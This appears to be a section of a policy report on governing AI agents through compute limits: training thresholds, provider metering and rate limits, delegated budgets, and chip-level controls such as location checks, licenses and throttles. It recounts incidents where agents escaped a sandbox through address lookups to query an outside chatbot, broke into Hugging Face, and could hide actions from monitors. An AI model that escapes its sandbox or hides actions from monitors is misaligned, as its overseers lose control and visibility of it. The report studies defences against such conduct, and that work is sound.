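Defenders of training thresholds treat compute as a first filter, not an exact measure of risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves, compute and cost may be the only workable substitutes. If a threshold only requires registration, a company whose model is wrongly included just has to file some paperwork. This is a good defense of notification duties, but it would be much weaker if a government used the same threshold to ban models.

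Ruiloba Portilla's results provide another argument for training thresholds. If the models with the most training do best at every token budget, then anyone who wants the greatest ability still needs a large training run, which the threshold will catch. A regulator that only wants to know about the most capable systems can rely on this, but it is less useful to one worried about a particular dangerous ability, which a smaller model may reach with more inference.

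Defenders can also point out that heavy inference costs money and needs chips that somebody can see. This is true only of large operations. Take a model with 50 billion active parameters that spends 10 million tokens on one problem, 10,000 times as many as a typical answer of 1,000 tokens:

2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 10¹⁸ FLOP

An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed would need just under three hours for one attempt. Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for a similar chip, so the attempt would cost less than $10, and no inspector would notice it. A company making a million such attempts a day would need about 117,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide even if they were spread over several sites.

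### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix would be to count inference compute toward the threshold. Ord objects that the law would then have to regulate how people use a model, not just the model itself, as it does now. And if the total included every user's inference, a harmless chatbot would be classed as dangerous once enough people used it. Inference per task would be a better measure of ability, but the developer cannot know before release how much compute a user will use on one task.

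Ord suggests keeping the high threshold for all models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This rule is easier to apply because it depends only on the model. But developers now give many models that kind of training, so the change might do little more than lower the threshold for most new models.

Capability tests avoid the problem of counting compute because they measure what a system can do, but their results still depend on how much inference the tester allows. A tester who stops after 100,000 tokens may pass a model that could do something dangerous with 2 million, and a model that passes this year may fail next year with better software around it. Tests therefore need large inference budgets and have to be repeated after release. That is expensive, so a regulator would still want a compute threshold to choose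 which models to test, as Heim and Koessler propose.

The law could also tie duties to the company instead of the model. California and New York already do this in part through their revenue tests. A trigger based on a company's total annual spending on compute would cover failed experiments, reinforcement learning and internal agents without requiring anyone to assign each operation to a model. It would also be easier to audit. Anthropic, for example, reports its total spending on compute and infrastructure, but according to Tom's Hardware, the company runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between activities.

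A trigger based on the company rather than the model would cover a rich company's harmless products along with its dangerous ones, unless later tests separated them. It would also miss a small group that downloads an open-weight model and rents a few hundred chips. Because a company might move work to an affiliate, the law would have to count a company and its affiliates together, as California's revenue test does.

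### What a runtime limit would change

A runtime limit would deal best with scale. It could limit the number of agents a company runs, however much compute was used to train their model, and it could apply to the company's own staff as well as to customers. Training thresholds do neither. A runtime limit would also directly restrict the millions of copies that Amodei describes, from the first day a developer could run them.

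It would do much less about a single attempt that uses a lot of compute. The example above used 10 million tokens, and an ordinary programming agent can use millions in a long day's work. A ceiling low enough to stop the dangerous attempt would also stop ordinary programming work. A runtime gate might help more, if the provider can withhold further compute until someone has checked what the agent is doing.

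Whether a limit on inference compute applies to inference done during training depends on how the limit is defined. A developer can avoid a limit that covers only "deployed" systems by running the same model on the same chips and calling it reinforcement learning. If the limit covers all inference, the developer will need a separate allowance for training, and someone will have to check which inference is part of training.

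A runtime limit would not stop anyone from improving a model through fine-tuning, distillation or better data. It would also go out of date for the same reason a training threshold does. If the cost of a given result keeps falling even 27-fold a year, much of it because models and software need less compute, a fixed limit will soon allow work it was meant to prevent. Hooker's objection about risk also applies, since an agent searching for a new antibiotic and one searching for a way into a hospital's computers can use the same number of FLOP.

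## Meters and limits that providers already apply to running agents

A runtime limit needs a meter and a way to refuse further work, and the companies that serve AI models already have both. They count the tokens in every request because they charge for them. They also cap how fast each customer can send requests, so that one customer cannot overload the servers. Ansari searched the documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) had published by May 22, 2026, and found that all four did both at full commercial scale.

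### What the meter counts

When an agent sends a request to a model, the provider returns a usage record along with the answer. Anthropic's record lists input and output tokens, and shows how many tokens the model used for reasoning and how many the server wrote to or read from a cache. OpenAI also reports the number of reasoning tokens, although it shows customers only summaries of the reasoning.

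The cache matters a great deal for agents because an agent normally sends its whole history again at each step, with a little new text at the end. After 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, an agent has sent about 5 million input tokens, of which only 100,000 were new. A cache stores the model's calculations for the earlier text so that the server does not have to repeat them. A regulator who put all 5 million tokens into the inference formula would therefore greatly overstate the compute. However, OpenAI's standard cache expires after 5 to 10 idle minutes, or an hour at most, so an agent that waits two hours for a slow tool may make the server process its whole history again.

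Converting tokens into FLOP also requires the model's number of active parameters, because a million tokens from a small model may take a hundredth of the compute of a million from a large one. Developers of closed models rarely publish this number, so an outsider with only the customer's bill could not do the conversion, though the developer easily could.

### Rate limits and the token bucket

Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists three limits that apply across a customer's whole organization: requests per minute, input tokens per minute and output tokens per minute. If a request would exceed any of them, the server refuses it and returns a 429 error that includes how long to wait. Claude customers on AWS can also see how many tokens they have left and when the count resets, according to AWS's *Rate limits*.

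Anthropic enforces these limits with a method called the token bucket, which Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes as continuously replenishing a customer's capacity up to a maximum. The method needs two numbers, the bucket's capacity and its refill rate, and works as follows:

1. The bucket starts full.
2. When a request arrives, the server adds the tokens that have accumulated since the last request, up to the capacity.
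3. If the bucket holds enough for the request, the server subtracts the request's tokens and runs it.
4. If it does not, the server refuses the request and subtracts nothing.

Take a bucket that holds 100,000 tokens and refills at 1,000 a second.

| Time | In the bucket | Request | Result | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100,000 | 70,000 | Runs | 30,000 |
| 10 seconds | 40,000 | 50,000 | Refused; wait 10 seconds | 40,000 |
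| 20 seconds | 50,000 | 50,000 | Runs | 0 |
| 200 seconds | 100,000 | 20,000 | Runs | 80,000 |

The bucket would have gained 180,000 tokens in the three minutes before the last request, but it holds only 100,000, so the rest are lost. A customer therefore cannot save unused tokens from a quiet week and use them in one burst. The most a customer can use in a given period is the bucket's capacity plus the refill rate times the length of the period, or about 86.5 million tokens a day here. For the 50-billion-parameter model used in earlier examples, the refill rate corresponds to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about a tenth of an H100's peak.

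The same algorithm can enforce other kinds of limits. It becomes a fixed budget for one task if the refill rate is zero. A small capacity prevents bursts, and Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. To limit compute directly, a provider would subtract estimated FLOP instead of tokens. The provider can't know in advance how long an answer will be, so it would have to reserve the maximum and return the unused part.

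Commercial limits can be very high. In May 2026 Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute and its highest standard tier allowed up to 10 million. The higher limit amounts to 14.4 billion tokens a day, enough for 7,200 agents to read 2 million tokens each during a task. OpenAI also sets daily limits on requests and tokens, with separate limits for each model.

### Spending caps, effort settings and suspension

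Customers also face spending limits. Anthropic sets a monthly spending cap for each of its tiers, now called Start, Build and Scale, and customers can set a lower cap of their own. Because reasoning tokens cost money, a spending cap limits long reasoning as well as the number of requests. But if prices per token fall, the same cap will allow more compute.

Other settings act on a single request or session. Google lets customers choose among four levels of "thinking" for its Gemini 3 models, from minimal to high. The software that runs an agent's loop can stop it after a set number of steps or minutes. Google also lets a customer run code in its sandbox, an isolated environment for executing programs, at most 1,000 times a minute. The customer controls the thinking level and usually the loop, so neither would restrain a customer who wanted the agent to do more.

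A provider can cut off a customer that breaks its rules. Anthropic's usage policy provides for slowing down an account, then suspending it, then terminating it. Suspension is the closest thing in commercial use to an off-switch for agents. Providers also retire old models, normally with notice, which stops every agent that depends on them.

### Passing a budget to other agents

A token limit per task has to cover the copies an agent starts, because separate budgets add up quickly. If every agent has a budget of 2 million tokens and starts three copies, there are 40 agents after three generations of copies, and together they can use 80 million tokens.

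The simplest remedy is to take each copy's token budget out of its parent's. A parent with 2 million tokens might use 200,000 on planning and give 400,000 to each of three new agents, leaving itself 600,000. One of the three finishes after using 250,000, and its remaining 150,000 go back to the parent. Another starts two helpers, whose tokens must come from its own 400,000. The parent and all its descendants together never use more than 2 million tokens, however many agents they start.

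A parent agent could divide its tokens among its helpers, but this can leave tokens idle with an agent that does not need them. The parent would also have to divide its refill rate, or a thousand agents could spend a modest total all at once. Alternatively, the provider could charge every request to the agent that made it and to all its ancestors, and refuse the request if any of their accounts was empty. The agents would then share one pool, although a runaway helper could drain it unless that helper also had its own cap.

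Providers already support budgets for teams and individuals within a customer's overall budget. Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits* (2025) explains that a customer can set smaller limits for workspaces inside its organization. A company can also send its programmers' requests through a gateway, a server between them and the model. Anthropic documents a gateway that enforces a separate spending cap for each programmer under the company's shared quota.

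Extending this to agents would require every request to carry an identifier linking the agent to its parent. The provider would have to issue the identifiers and keep the balances, because an agent that kept its own accounts could change them. Ansari considered a related idea, in which systems verify what each agent in a delegation chain was meant to do. He left it out of his taxonomy because he found at most one academic source for it and no company offering it.

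### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

The taxonomy contains six mechanisms for monitoring inference, seven for verifying what providers report and seven for enforcing rules. Ansari rated fifteen of the twenty as currently deployable, meaning at least one major provider has the underlying technology in production. He expected two more within two or three years and thought another two needed five to ten years of research. He called the last one, measuring the energy each request uses, speculative.

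Ansari's ratings take account of twelve kinds of adversary who might try to defeat a mechanism. He combined three levels of resources with four roles (the model's developer, the deployer that serves it, the user, and somebody who fine-tunes it). The mechanisms closest to a runtime compute limit scored as follows.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
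| Token accounting per request | Deployable | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Cache and reasoning-token accounting | Deployable | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Rate limiting | Deployable | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Off-switch and suspension | Deployable | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with a state's resources. Against a state that deploys the model itself, none is adequate and seventeen are inadequate. Most depend on the deployer to run the meter honestly, and a state with its own servers can remove it.

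Rate limiting is one of three measures that Ansari considers partly effective against such a state. He reasons that the state would still need quota from some platform to reach commercial scale. This assessment seems too generous, because a government with its own chips and a copy of the weights does not need anyone's platform. The other two measures rely on cryptography and have a better claim to being partly effective.

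Ansari may, however, be too harsh about fine-tuning. Someone who retrains a model can teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests but cannot train away a quota that the provider's server enforces, so limits on compute withstand fine-tuning better than filters on what a model writes. Ansari acknowledges that rate limits and account suspension can survive fine-tuning, but he still rates the off-switch inadequate against the most capable fine-tuners because he scores each mechanism as a whole and gives no credit for the parts outside the model.

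All these ratings are one author's judgment. A second person rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, but nobody checked the adversary ratings. To confirm that each feature appeared in a provider's documentation, Ansari searched for keywords rather than reading the documents in full. The counts of adequate and inadequate cells therefore deserve much less weight than the finding that providers count tokens and limit rates, which anyone with an account can confirm.

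### What a billing limit lacks as a safety limit

Anthropic says its limits exist to reduce accidental overspending and to share resources fairly. They serve those purposes well, but customers who want higher limits can usually get them. OpenAI moves customers to tiers with higher limits as their total payments reach set amounts, from $5 to $1,000. Under a safety limit, a customer who wanted to run ten times as many agents would have to show that it was safe.

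Such a limit would also require the provider to know who the customer is, because otherwise one person could open five accounts and receive five quotas. Opening an account takes an email address and a means of payment, and providers ask for identity documents only in some circumstances. The know-your-customer checks on large chip rentals require more than this.

Even an honest customer can have several quotas, because Anthropic, AWS and Google all sell access to Anthropic's Claude models, each with its own accounts and limits. AWS sets separate quotas for each region and model. Anthropic counts requests against one quota whether the customer asks for processing in the United States or anywhere in the world, so a company can combine totals within its own service. Combining totals across competing providers would require central reporting of the kind Egan and Heim proposed for chip rentals.

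Ansari compares this with the rules against money laundering. Banks report suspicious transactions, and national agencies exchange what they learn, because criminals move money to whichever bank or country watches least closely. The comparison is useful but overstates how ready AI is for such a system, since banks have had thirty years to build theirs across more than 200 jurisdictions. An AI request may also come from one country and run in another, on servers owned by a company from a third, and no rule settles which government's limit would apply.

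The provider also sets its own billing limits and can raise one for a favored customer, or for itself, without telling anyone. A safety limit needs someone outside the company who can set the number or at least refuse a change, and a record that lets an auditor check later whether the company kept to it. Usage records are a good start, but different meters may give different figures. For instance, the gateway for programmers enforces its caps using its own estimate of spending, which may differ from the bill. Later sections discuss how an outsider could verify such records through attestation.

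### OpenAI's September 2026 pause

Companies can also stop their own agents. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues about a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When those searches failed, the agent found that the system that looks up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and it used lookups to send questions to another company's public chatbot. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reports that after a test question worked, the agent sent 18 more.

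OpenAI's automatic stop did not trigger. Staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the network gap was closed and had tested the system further. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause with other incidents, but OpenAI gave the network gap as the reason in its statement.

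OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters whenever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. OpenAI had done something similar in July, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

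By August OpenAI also had a standing rule for when staff should pause an agent's activity. Automated detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token it writes, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that review the agent's actions. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the September alert was of this kind, they were two hours late. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, so monitoring agents that run on 1,000 H100s would take roughly another 200, while counting their tokens would take almost no compute by comparison.

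These measures are runtime gates, which stopped models based on what the models could do and which tools they could reach, regardless of how much compute they used. A compute ceiling would have helped little in September, because an agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 450,000 tokens in two and a half hours, well within a normal budget for programming work. The outside chatbot also answered the 18 questions with its own operator's compute, which OpenAI's meter would not have counted.

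OpenAI resumed training and internal inference on October 1, after a pause that it counted as 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company mentioned only internal inference, which suggests that customers' agents had kept running. During the pause, it set teams of agents to attack its research systems, and they found ways out that OpenAI had not known about. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that frontier training now runs without internet access.

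The pause is good evidence that a large developer can halt tool-using agents across its research and accept the consequences. It is weaker evidence for relying on developers to do so, because OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting and itself decided that it had met them. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

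### Agents inside the company

Customer limits do not apply to a company's own staff. In a July update on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) said that the unreleased model involved was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. Such a model has no price list or usage tier. OpenAI deactivated it after the attack, but until then no customer contract or outside rule had limited how much compute it could use.

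A developer may also remove safeguards on purpose. OpenAI had switched off the models' protections against hacking for its test, and Transformer, a publication about AI policy, took the attack as proof that models run without guardrails inside AI companies. Until August, OpenAI mainly monitored internal coding agents and its largest reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every run that used tools.

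Ansari's taxonomy offers little here. He marks the mechanism as not applicable in 45 of the 60 ratings where the developer is the adversary, because his mechanisms mostly act between a provider and somebody else. Developers meter their chips internally, since teams compete for them and every hour costs money, so a law could require developers to keep and report those figures. The developer would still control both the meter and the agents, so the figures would need an outside check far more than a customer's bill does.

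### Models that people run themselves

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an account, so no provider can count its tokens, refuse its requests or suspend it. The user can also delete any limit built into the software. Ansari describes the same gap for networks that split one request among many volunteers' computers, although a rule might still apply to such a network's operator or common protocol.

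The gap is smaller for large operations. Someone running thousands of agents on an open-weight model will probably rent the chips from a company that bills by the chip-hour. That company can cap the hours or end the rental without seeing any tokens, but it cannot easily tell whether the chips are running ten agents that each use a lot of compute or a thousand that each use little. If the user owns the chips, only a control built into the hardware could enforce a limit, and no provider now offers one.

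### What the records reveal

Providers often store much more than token counts, which reveal little by themselves. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days to look for abuse, though approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs or not retained at all. When customers use certain powerful models through Google's cloud, including some of Anthropic's, Google keeps prompts and answers for 60 days, regardless of the developer's own policy. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished work, so a government with access to such logs would learn far more than how much compute somebody used.

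Ansari thinks monitoring individual requests is legally closer to the surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unresolved whether European and American privacy law allows such monitoring in the detail that enforcement might need. A monthly ceiling needs little detail, because the provider only has to keep a running total for each customer and can discard each record once it has been added. A budget for each task needs more, since the provider must know which requests belong together. Even if those records leave out the text of the requests, they can show when people work and which projects are busy.

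A gate that depends on what an agent is doing is the most intrusive, because a person or program has to read the agent's work. It would also have been the most useful kind of control in September.

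## Controls built into chips: location checks, licenses, meters and throttles

A control built into a chip would stay with it after the sale, so it could cover uses that a provider's token limits cannot, such as a developer's internal agents and open-weight models running on privately owned chips. Researchers call such a control a hardware-enabled mechanism. It reports on or restricts the chip's use, and can be in the chip itself, its firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs it) or its enclosure.

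*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware, which are separate from Ansari's later list for inference. Seven monitor chips, six verify claims about them and seven enforce rules. Several, such as export controls and inspections, involve no change to the chip. Ansari rates a mechanism "currently deployable" if a production system or functional prototype exists, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if it is only a concept. The mechanisms closest to use mostly monitor chips or rely on officials and cloud companies to act. All the mechanisms that would count or stop computation inside the chip require R&D.

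### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check is the most nearly ready of the mechanisms that involve the chip itself. It needs a chip with a secret key stored inside and a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place. It works as follows:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

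No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 300 km ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, would take at least 25 milliseconds at the full speed of light. In practice it would take at least 38, because light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further, since the chip must lie inside the circle around each landmark.

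The method can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. Busy networks often delay replies, so a slow answer from a chip in Singapore does not show that anyone has moved it. A regulator would need landmarks close to the approved data centers and a rule for chips that keep answering slowly. It is also hard to tell which side of a border a chip is on, because each extra millisecond can add as much as 150 km to the radius within which the chip could be, and a data center in Hanoi is less than 200 km from China.

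To fake a location, a smuggler would have to extract the missing chip's key and use it in a device near the landmark. Ansari considers this check harder to fool than GPS or radio tags. He cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmarks could be enough, at a cost below $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could sign the replies. Ansari therefore considers the software version feasible in the near term, but a tamper-resistant hardware version still requires research and development.

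A location check doesn't show who is using the chip, or for what. If a company in Shenzhen rented the Singapore chip over the internet, the check would still measure 10 milliseconds.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress may soon require some form of checking through the Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the pending defense bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the act on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Representative Huizenga offered a fuller version in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Eastland reported in December that the final negotiations had changed the measure very little, so the June text is probably a good guide to the law, although details such as deadlines could still differ.

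Under that text, the Secretary of Commerce must require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted them. Permitted mechanisms include signal-delay checks, regular audits at the buyer's site, and periodic statements from US-headquartered or other reliable companies that they can account for all their chips. Because audits and statements qualify, a data center could comply without any of its chips reporting a location. The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

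If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the June text would set these deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required for exports | One year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 2028 |
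| Stronger mechanisms, if the Secretary wants them | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The original Senate bill of 2025, as Congress published it, was stricter. It allowed 180 days and required location verification on every covered chip.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), whose author claims no legal expertise, criticizes the committee's March version for these delays and for requiring only "periodic" audits. Nuclear inspectors come at short notice because an owner who knows the date can prepare. The criticism is fair, and a recent smuggling case supports it. *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (Exame, 2026) reports that US prosecutors allege a network sent about $510 million worth of servers to China within a few weeks in 2025 and used replica servers to fool inspectors. Replicas that pass a visual count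 would still fail a location check, because they can't sign a landmark's random number with the real chip's key.

The June text also weakens the March version's reporting requirement, a change that may matter more than the deadlines. The March version said the final rule must require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, while the June text says the rule "may" require this. Without such a duty, a company could notice that a thousand chips had stopped responding and not tell the government.

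The requirements cover only exported chips designed or marketed for AI data centers. Commerce may, but need not, keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million through 2031. The June text does not require chips to count or limit their own computation.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

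Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible. On November 30, 2026, three days before its chief executive testified at a public Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia will use the software to verify the identity and location of chips during government inspections, and will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

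The customer installs an open-source program on its servers to read data about the chips and send it to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia can estimate which country a chip is in from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the software also uses attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement that its parts are genuine and nobody has altered their configuration. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, as compatible with the monitoring but not with this attestation.

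Fleet Intelligence is good evidence that Nvidia can locate chips when the owner cooperates, but much weaker evidence that it can locate smuggled chips, because smugglers would not install the program. Jacobs made this point in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, when the software was still optional. Nvidia can now pressure customers to install it, because it controls their supply of new chips. Even before the November 30 announcement, it required Southeast Asian cloud companies to enroll if they wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But Nvidia has not given a timetable for the neoclouds or said what will happen to those that refuse. The software covers a little over 100,000 chips, around 1% of the world's stock as Epoch AI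 estimated it for the end of 2025.

The software goes beyond what the Chip Security Act would require by recording how busy each chip is, how much power it draws and how heavily it uses its memory, so it could serve as a rough meter of total use. However, it can't slow a chip or switch it off, and it doesn't show who is renting the chip. Even a perfect count of the chips deployed by Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion, would not settle whether Chinese customers were using them remotely. Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of those chips.

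### Licenses that carry a budget

Offline licensing would make a chip's operation depend on permission that runs out. In the version that Ansari attributes to Aarne, Fist and Withers, among others, a small processor on the AI chip holds a signed certificate that a regulator must periodically renew. "Offline" means the chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection, because its operator can fetch a license elsewhere and load it. If the license also carries a usage budget, the system works like this:

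1. The chip generates a random number, which the operator sends to the licensing authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a license containing that number and an allowance of computation.
3. The chip checks the signature using a public key that its maker built in, and adds the allowance to a counter.
4. The counter falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until somebody loads a new license.

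The random number prevents the operator from using an old license twice. For an idea of the quantities, take an H100 that a regulator expects to run at half its peak speed for a week:

0.5 × (989 × 10¹²) × 604,800 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At full speed the chip would use up this budget in about three and a half days. An agent task that processes 2 million tokens with a 50-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the license would cover around 1,500 such tasks.

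The most detailed design that Ansari describes is by Petrie, who would scatter thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and checks licenses independently. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. If a block's allowance runs out, it halts the circuitry it controls, and the resulting errors make the chip useless. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single enclosure protects them.

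RAND, a research organization, describes a gentler form of licensing in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which suggests that buyers will tolerate some restrictions on what their chips can do. The H100 also has counters that record its floating-point operations, and a license could set a maximum for them. Using these counters would be the cheapest way to build a meter. Ansari thinks it is also the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because the counters exist for debugging and software can access them.

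Petrie's own long list of possible attacks includes design errors, tricks that disguise work as something the chip doesn't count, and brief voltage disturbances that make a block accept a bad signature. Judging by the cost of protecting smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors are too few for a block that resists such attacks. The design does have one advantage over a location check, because a block that only verifies signatures has no private key to steal. The licensing authority holds the private key, and a thief who copied it could issue licenses for every chip in the system.

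A compute budget on each chip is an imprecise way to limit agents. The chip counts operations without identifying which agent or customer they are for, or whether they are for training or inference. An operator with 1,000 licensed chips could give the whole allowance to one agent or divide it among thousands. Per-agent budgets would still need the provider's software, which could not raise the overall limit set by the chips.

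An allowance of operations doesn't by itself limit how much a chip can do in a month. An owner can leave licensed chips idle for six months, then use the saved budgets in one burst, unless the chips have a clock that the owner can't alter. Ansari notes that Sastry and colleagues called this kind of enforcement "highly speculative" in 2024.

### A secure processor beside the accelerator

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put the control in a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, with both inside a sealed enclosure. The processor would monitor all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip, check the work against a set of rules, allow or block it, and keep a signed record. The designers call it flexible because the owner and the authority could agree on new rules after the sale, whereas the function of Petrie's blocks is fixed in silicon.

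In Ansari's description of the proposal by Petrie and others, the processor could count operations across many chips without counting any twice. It could also check the conditions under which someone deploys a model and support claims about what a chip did or did not compute (see the next section). If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

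Of the proposals here, FlexHEG comes closest to a complete runtime gate. A FlexHEG rule might let a model use compute only while its total use stayed under a ceiling and a current approval named the data center it ran in. The same rule would apply to a customer's agent and to an unreleased model on a developer's own servers, provided the developer's chips had the FlexHEG processor.

All the chip's traffic would pass through the guarantee processor, and no published work shows how much that would slow the chip. The processor would also be a single point of failure, although a designer can spend far more on protecting one enclosure than on each of ten thousand blocks. Petrie and his co-authors recommend open-source designs so that outsiders can look for flaws. They are confident that some variant is feasible but concede that early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules, and that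 strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari rates FlexHEG as requiring R&D.

### Throttling a chip while it runs

Licenses and FlexHEG mainly guard against an owner who wants to break the rules. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) instead consider an AI agent that has broad access to the computer it runs on and might tamper with any software meant to restrain it. They propose circuits that slow the chip and can't be reached by any software. Unlike an off-switch, the circuits could respond in proportion to the operator's level of concern and allow other work on the same chip to continue.

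Ma and Forzani tested the idea by simulating Nvidia's A100, and nobody has yet built the circuits. The simulated chip did the matrix multiplications that take up most of a language model's running time. They cut one resource at a time, down to an eighth of its normal level, or raised delays to eight times normal. They measured the slowdown separately for reading a prompt and for generating tokens.

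The four chosen throttles all act on the chip's memory system. The L2 cache is fast memory that all the processor cores share, and "shared memory" is a smaller store inside each core. A flip-flop is a circuit that holds one bit.

| What the throttle cuts | Speed lost reading a prompt | Speed lost generating tokens | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 cache response time | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
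| L2 cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to shared memory | 63% | 17% | None |

The paper gives a rounded estimate of under about 10,000 flip-flops for each of the four throttles, though its formulas give slightly more for two of them. Either figure is tiny on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. All four throttles reuse methods that chip designers know well. For example, the bandwidth throttle is a token bucket, an algorithm that providers also use for rate limits.

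The two columns differ because, as with memory bandwidth, a chip waits for data when generating tokens but is busy calculating when reading a prompt, so extra delay mainly affects generation. A smaller cache mainly affects prompt reading, where many cores reuse the same data and have to fetch it again from slower memory if it doesn't fit in the cache.

An operator could therefore slow an agent's writing without much affecting how fast it reads, or the reverse. Most pairs of throttles overlapped, so the second had less effect than it would have had alone. A few pairs reinforced each other, such as a smaller cache and slower main memory while the model was reading a prompt. The throttles slowed most of six ordinary science and graphics programs less than they slowed the language models, whereas disabling cores slowed nearly all six.

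The throttles also act quickly. The chip can change the setting in one clock cycle, and in the prompt-reading tests its speed settled within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The paper puts this at roughly 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a mistake, though even that would be fast enough.

The results may not carry over fully to agents. Ma and Forzani used contexts of at most 4,096 tokens, and an agent that has worked for hours may have 100,000. Cache delays slowed the step that relates each new token to earlier text far less than they slowed the rest of token generation. That step took little of the running time in their tests but can take much more in a long context, so the 80% loss would probably shrink. The cache delay also had less effect when the chip processed many requests together, as a busy provider's chips do. Above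 roughly 500 to 1,000 requests at once, the other three throttles were more effective. An operator would have to choose the throttle to suit the workload.

Ma and Forzani argue that an agent could not recover much speed by rewriting its software, because the programs they used already adapt to the hardware. They did not test an agent that tried to do this. They also leave open how anyone would know when to throttle. The signal to throttle could come from a detector on the chip, which needs better methods for interpreting models, or from an outside authority, whose signature the chip would check.

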